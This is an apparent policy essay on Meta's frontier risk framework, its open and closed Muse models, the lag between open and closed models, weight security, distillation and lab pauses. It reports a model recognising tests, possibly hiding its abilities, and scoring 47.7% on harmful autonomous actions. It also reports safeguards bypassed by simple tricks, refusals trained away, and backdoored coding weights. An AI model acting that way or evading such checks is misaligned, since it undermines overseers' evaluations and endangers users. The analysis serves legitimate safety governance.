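A model could make a small, moderately skilled group much more likely to succeed at making a known toxic agent, even if the group might have managed without it. Meta would have rated such a model high risk in 2025 because it gives significant uplift, and would still do so in 2026 because it is a material factor. Under both versions, Meta has to reduce the risk to moderate before releasing the model. Refusals and account monitoring might do that in an app, but they would do little for published weights, since users can train the refusals away, as OpenAI did with its own open-weight model. Unless Meta found a safeguard that survived such training, it would have to keep the model closed.

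A better model might be the only way the group could make the agent. If Meta plans to offer that model through an app and the safeguards work, it isn't critical under either version. If Meta plans to publish the weights and can't find a lasting safeguard, the model is critical under both. Meta would then have stopped development and looked for other barriers under the 2025 version, but under the 2026 version it could continue if it judged the risks acceptable, at least according to the table.

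Meta could also drop its plan to publish the model. It would then no longer consider the model critical, even though the model hadn't changed. That is sensible as long as the weights are safe. If somebody steals them, the model is in roughly the situation Meta considered critical, and the app's safeguards no longer apply.

### What Meta has released and kept

In July 2025, Zuckerberg called for caution about open releases because, he said, superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" (Fortune, 2025). Over the following year, Meta released both open and closed models, and Fortune (2026) described Meta's commitment to open weights as blurred.

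Meta released Muse Spark, the first model in a new family, in April 2026 but kept its weights closed. It put the model into its assistant, Meta AI, and at first didn't offer a programming interface. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the company rated the model's chemical and biological risks as high before safeguards. The model did substantially better than human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and Meta couldn't rule out that it would help someone carry out a threat scenario. After Meta added refusals and monitoring, it rated the remaining risk moderate or lower. The finished assistant gave safe responses to 98% of BioTIER requests, while two of the three rival models Meta tested scored below 80%.

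Meta also compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weight models on tasks that are obstacles to a real attack. One of them matched Muse Spark on carrying out an attack, beat it on biological threats by 56% to 50%, and trailed on chemical threats by 53% to 67%. Meta still rated Muse Spark high. It could have argued that the marginal risk was small because people could already download similar help, but it didn't.

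In hacking tests, Muse Spark solved 65% of the puzzles in the Cybench benchmark on the first try but none of the ten longer scenarios in another test. Meta rated the model's hacking risk moderate or lower. It didn't test what would happen if attackers retrained the model, because it assumed that users wouldn't have the weights. It did test a version without refusals, which indicates some of what a thief could do with the model, but not how much further training could add.

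Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. The *Muse Glimmer 30B* model card rates its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). In early September it released Muse Spark 1.3 but wouldn't say whether it would publish those weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

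Two releases in October made the policy clearer. On the 12th, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced the company's "most capable models", Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which customers can use only through Meta's programming interface and its coding product. Three days later, Meta published the 816 billion weights of Muse Spark Open. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI models, called it the strongest American open model "by quite some margin". The model can run on two desktop computers, so a user doesn't need a cloud company that might notice misuse.

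Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says Meta published the model because open weights bring the benefits of AI to everyone and help safety research across the field. Meta gave the model additional safety training because anyone would be able to download it. Meta also reported that the model met the release thresholds in its new Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The announcement doesn't list those thresholds or mention whether Meta has restored the promise to stop development.

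That doesn't fully explain the release. In April, Meta rated the original Muse Spark high risk before safeguards, and those safeguards included monitoring users, which Meta can't do once they run the model themselves. Muse Spark Open is a different version, and its extra training may have removed dangerous knowledge rather than only teaching it to refuse. Meta may also have changed its thresholds, though it was still using the April framework in July, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. The best evidence of safety would be a test in which skilled people tried to train the safeguards away and failed to get dangerous help. Meta put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report soon, but people could already download the weights.

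Keeping Muse Wonder closed while publishing a weaker model is consistent with withholding Meta's most dangerous models, but also with wanting to sell its best ones. In 2024 Zuckerberg said that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, but Meta now has an API and subscribers. If Muse Wonder still posed only a moderate risk after Meta had trained it as an attacker would, safety under the framework would be a poor reason to keep it closed, while the commercial reason would remain.

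### Who checks the tests, the decisions and the locks

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI models for deception, has already found one problem with the evidence behind Meta's ratings. Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined, and a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or hide what it can do. Meta replied that this had affected behaviour in 3 of the 20 evaluations it checked, none of which concerned dangerous abilities or the decision to launch. In Meta's own tests of dangerous abilities, Muse Spark also almost never mentioned being tested. That is reassuring, but Meta admits that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make its results look credible, and that tests of behaviour alone can't rule this out.

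The sample limits deserve some suspicion too. For models that pass certain ability tests, the 2026 framework sets a sample limit of 50% on a test of how often a model takes harmful actions when it can act on its own. Muse Spark scored 47.7%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Meta announced the framework and Muse Spark's safety report on the same day. It calls the limit illustrative, and there is no evidence that it chose the number to let its own model through. But Meta can't expect outsiders to put much weight on a narrow pass when it set the limit and tested the model at about the same time.

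Meta also makes these decisions internally. In 2025 it left approval to an unnamed leadership team. Since April 2026 the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, who works under that officer, have set the risk ratings and confirmed changes to the framework, and either can approve a deployment. The board of directors has general oversight of product and regulatory compliance, but Meta doesn't require it to vote on the thresholds or on a release. Employees can report violations anonymously, but the reports go to the same two executives and an internal governance team.

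Meta describes its security for model weights in five short points. It keeps a central inventory of the weights and searches for unregistered copies. It scores each saved version of a model for sensitivity and applies stricter controls to higher-scoring versions. It limits who can read or change the files, watches for theft and tampering, and studies likely attackers.

These are sensible measures, and scoring versions during training helps with the risk that someone steals a model before Meta has finished testing it. But Meta doesn't say what kind of attacker its defences should stop, and its five points include no results from outside security tests. A reader can't tell whether the defences would stop a criminal gang, let alone a state. Meta has good reason to keep the details secret, but it could publish a security level or the conclusion of an independent audit without helping thieves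 much.

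## Whether open release makes laboratory security pointless

Laboratories that guard their weights compete with companies that publish models nearly as good. That suggests an argument that the guarding is a waste of money:

1. Guarding a model's weights is worthwhile only because it keeps dangerous abilities from hostile actors.
2. A published model of equal ability gives those abilities to everyone, including hostile actors.
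3. So once an equal model is public, guarding the closed one gains nothing.

The third statement follows from the first two, but the argument depends on the words "only" and "equal", and both are doubtful. Anthropic and OpenAI make a similar argument when they say that strict protections may do little good if a rival's comparable model has none.

### What people conclude from it

Some critics accept the second premise and want companies to stop publishing dangerous models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes one of them, Papadatos, who says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Clem Delangue of Hugging Face argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can.

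Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang went further, proposing to track advanced chips, secure the weights of any model that terrorists could misuse, and build in safeguards, all indefinitely. Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that the nuclear version of this policy required extensive inspections, diplomacy and even military confrontation. That policy was somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas model weights are easy to get once they are online.

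A company could also conclude that it should stop paying for expensive security. That would save money and make research easier, but it is sensible only if the whole argument is right.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues instead in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a government trying to keep a fixed AI ability away from terrorists has to watch a growing number of people, with less and less success. The first model with that ability may need a world-class computing cluster, but a couple of years later the same ability often runs on a laptop's gaming chip. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, similarly argue that controlling the spread of AI gets less feasible as developers multiply, and that it also blocks good uses.

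Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time before a dangerous ability spreads. She wants governments and companies to use that time to, for example, prepare power grids for AI-driven hacking or stockpile protective equipment for an outbreak. She also supports delaying open releases for a while to lengthen the buffer. On this view, weight security is useful because stealing the weights gives the thief the ability before the buffer ends. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, or that somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

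### How far open models are behind

The time defenders get depends on the open-closed lag, the delay between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. Until the summer of 2026, American leaders took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

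The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, measures the lag with a method from school testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates models' abilities and the tests' difficulty from the results, then checks when American models first reached the same ability. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind. The estimate from tests DeepSeek chose was two months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that aren't public, which a developer can't easily train for. DeepSeek's model scored 97% on a public maths test, compared with 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 44% and 78%. The longer estimate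 is therefore more believable for that model.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index and gets a shorter lag. Other estimates focus on hacking, including one by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and another by Epoch, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise in *The Epoch Brief*. Raschka (2026) gives the newest general figure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, based on when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. The table also includes CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

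| Estimate | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best models since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
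| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

These figures don't show a steady trend, partly because they come from different tests. AISI did find that the lag on hacking, which was 6–10 months through most of 2025, had since shrunk. Luck may also distort the estimates. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) notes that the first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run. This luck favours closed models if testers run more of them.

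The estimates also cover only how long open models took to catch up in the past. On 3 December, the best closed model scored 368 on the index Raschka used, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Nobody can yet measure how long open models will take to reach 368.

An average lag can also hide a large difference in the most dangerous ability. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was close to the best American models on some coding tests. But UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that in 41 tests of exploiting flaws in a browser's code, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, making the target run any code the attacker chooses. The best hacking models achieved it in 20 tests on average.

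The next release, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was more worrying. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that the model was strong at building complete attacks by itself and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of cases. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they note that CAISI had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. So the second premise is right about what published models can do, though the best closed models are still more capable.

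### How Meta's open model compares

Muse Spark Open contributed little to this. When Meta released it in October, it scored 39 on the Artificial Analysis index, a widely used ranking of general ability, according to 凤凰网's *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* (2026). Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46, GLM-5.3 scored 45, and even Ling-3.1-flash, a new model from Ant Group, scored 41. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tied with Meta's model.

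Muse Spark Open did better in Meta's own tests. It beat the listed competitors at using software tools and on a test of job tasks, but it trailed Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on long software projects and other professional work. Lambert estimated that Meta's release and another American model, Reflection's Beam, had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. By December, Amazon's Ergo had become the leading American open model, though Raschka estimated that it was still 177 days behind the closed models.

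If other laboratories' security were pointless, Meta would not be the main reason, because anyone who wanted a strong open-weight model in October could already download one better than Meta's from a Chinese company.

### An invented example

Suppose that on 1 January a laboratory finishes a closed model that can break into a control system many water companies use. The laboratory warns the manufacturer, and by 1 June every water company has installed a fix. If the laboratory has weak security, a foreign intelligence agency steals the weights on 1 February. If it has strong security, the agency must wait until somebody publishes an equally capable model.

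| Equal open model appears | Time the agency can attack, with weak security | Time the agency can attack, with strong security | Time security saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September (8-month lag) | 4 months | None | 4 months |
| 1 May (4-month lag) | 4 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| 1 March (2-month lag) | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| 1 February (1-month lag) | 4 months | 4 months | None |

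Let S be the date of the theft, O the date of the open release and R the date when the repairs are finished. Security saves

min(O, R) − S,

or nothing if that is negative. A shorter lag brings O closer to S and shrinks the benefit, but security becomes pointless for this model only when the open release comes no later than the theft would have. With lags of three to eight months, it still buys useful time against a quick thief.

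The table leaves out attackers who could never have stolen the weights. A ransomware gang, for example, has to wait for the open model whether or not the laboratory is secure, so the water companies need to install the fix before that model is released.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3 came out in August with similar abilities, scoring 160 on Epoch's hacking index to Mythos Preview's 165. Defenders therefore had a head start of about four months. If a state had stolen Mythos Preview's weights in April, it could have searched for the same flaws at the same time.

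However, finding flaws is only the first step in repairing them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could use fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users to work out how to attack those users. It did this for about $1,000 per release. R is therefore the day users have the fix, and publishing the fix before then can help attackers.

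### What the argument leaves out

The argument doesn't apply to closed models that are ahead of every open one, which are also the models laboratories have most reason to guard. In October, the best closed models scored 171 on Epoch's hacking index, 11 points above GLM-5.3. Securing any single model becomes less valuable after a few months as open models catch up, but by then the laboratory will usually have a better one to protect.

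The lag between closed and open models also understates how far ahead unreleased models are, because researchers generally measure it from the day a closed model becomes public. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A thief could steal one of those private models, such as the prototype that helped break into Hugging Face.

Weight security also protects against tampering. An intruder who can change the weights could train a coding model to insert a hidden flaw whenever it works on a bank's software. The laboratory might then deliver the altered model to thousands of customers. Publishing another model of equal ability would not protect those customers.

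A stolen model can also help a rival's research. The rival could study how the model works, build on it instead of an older model, and use it to write code for the next one. Toner explicitly limits her case against nonproliferation to fixed abilities that terrorists might misuse. It doesn't cover attempts to slow a competing state at the frontier, where a few months may matter a lot. In his August 2026 essay for Meta, Zuckerberg likewise calls "even a two-month advantage" incredibly valuable, which makes it harder to treat the theft of a leading model as unimportant.

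So the word "only" in the first premise is wrong. Even if terrorists could download an equally dangerous model, a laboratory would still have to keep intruders from altering its own model or using it to catch up.

### Distillation

A rival can copy some of a closed model's abilities without taking its weights. In distillation, a developer sends the model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The weights never leave the laboratory's servers, so securing them better doesn't prevent this. The laboratory instead has to spot suspicious customers, limit what customers can ask or reveal less in the answers, all of which can annoy honest users.

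Distillation is also a common and legitimate technique, and the dispute is about distilling another developer's model. Meta trained its open-weight Muse Glimmer models on the answers of its own larger Muse Spark, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*.

Zuckerberg defends distillation in principle. He writes that "you can learn from anything you can observe", which is a reasonable description of how people and companies normally learn from one another. He adds that America can't lead in open models if it restricts itself. But Meta is less permissive with its own model, Muse Spark Open. Lambert found that the licence's conditions also apply to what the model writes, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train on its answers.

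Distillation weakens the case for weight security less than it appears to. It works only on models that outsiders can query, so a laboratory's unreleased models are safe from it unless somebody breaks in. It may also copy some abilities badly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other work. That would make sense if American models had refused most hacking requests, leaving a distiller few answers to learn from, although Kimi K3's developers may instead have put less effort into training it to hack.

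### When one company holds back

If several companies are going to publish models with the same dangerous ability, attackers will get it from whichever company publishes first. A company that withholds its model delays attackers only if it would have been first, and only until the next company publishes.

By this standard, withholding Muse Spark Open would have changed little, since stronger Chinese models were already available. Keeping Muse Wonder closed matters more. Lambert ranked Meta's new closed models behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and level with the best from OpenAI and Google. If Meta had published its closed models' weights, the lag would have immediately fallen to almost nothing. Wang said Meta generally doesn't open its strongest models, for both safety and capability reasons, according to 凤凰网's *Meta发布"美国最强"开放权重模型* (2026).

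Restraint in releasing weights may also spread. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety. In *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said this was the first such case they knew of at a Chinese laboratory. The weak safeguards that Fasano and colleagues found make the delay less impressive, but even a short delay gives defenders time.

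Governments could try to restrict publication, but an American ban wouldn't bind companies in China. Zuckerberg also opposes barring Americans from using foreign open models, because that would leave them with worse AI and concentrate power in fewer companies. A ban on use would do little against criminals, who could still download the models.

### Whether a laboratory should pause

Some laboratories can't protect their weights from a capable state and have to decide whether to stop training stronger models until they can. If the next model would be no better than those anyone can already download, its theft would add little danger from misuse, so fear of theft is a poor reason to pause. The laboratory would still need enough security to prevent tampering.

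For a laboratory that is ahead, the answer depends on the lag in a less obvious way. Suppose the laboratory in the invented example pauses for three months to improve its security. It then finishes its model on 1 April, nobody steals the model, and the water companies finish their repairs on 1 September, still five months later.

With an eight-month lag, the open model also arrives on 1 September. The pause has spared the water companies four months of exposure to the intelligence agency, and nobody else can attack. With a four-month lag, the open model arrives on 1 May, when the repairs have barely begun. The agency can attack for four months, just as it could without the pause, but every other attacker now has four months too, instead of one. The pause has made things worse because it delayed the defenders but not the open model.

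That result holds only if the open developer works independently. If it distills the laboratory's model, the pause delays its release too. Moving the open release to 1 August would give everyone one month to attack, which is much better than giving the agency four. Whether an American pause would help therefore depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on distillation.

A pause also prevents theft only if the thief has no equally good model to steal elsewhere. If a rival laboratory with weak security finishes a similar model in February, the agency can steal that one. A laboratory might therefore do better to pause together with its closest rivals, or to finish the model and give defenders access while keeping the weights on a few isolated machines.

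All of this assumes that defenders can use the time. Toner doubts that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. If defenders can't adapt, a pause doesn't deprive them of a useful head start, so the case for pausing is stronger. But the open model would still arrive on schedule unless its developers paused too.
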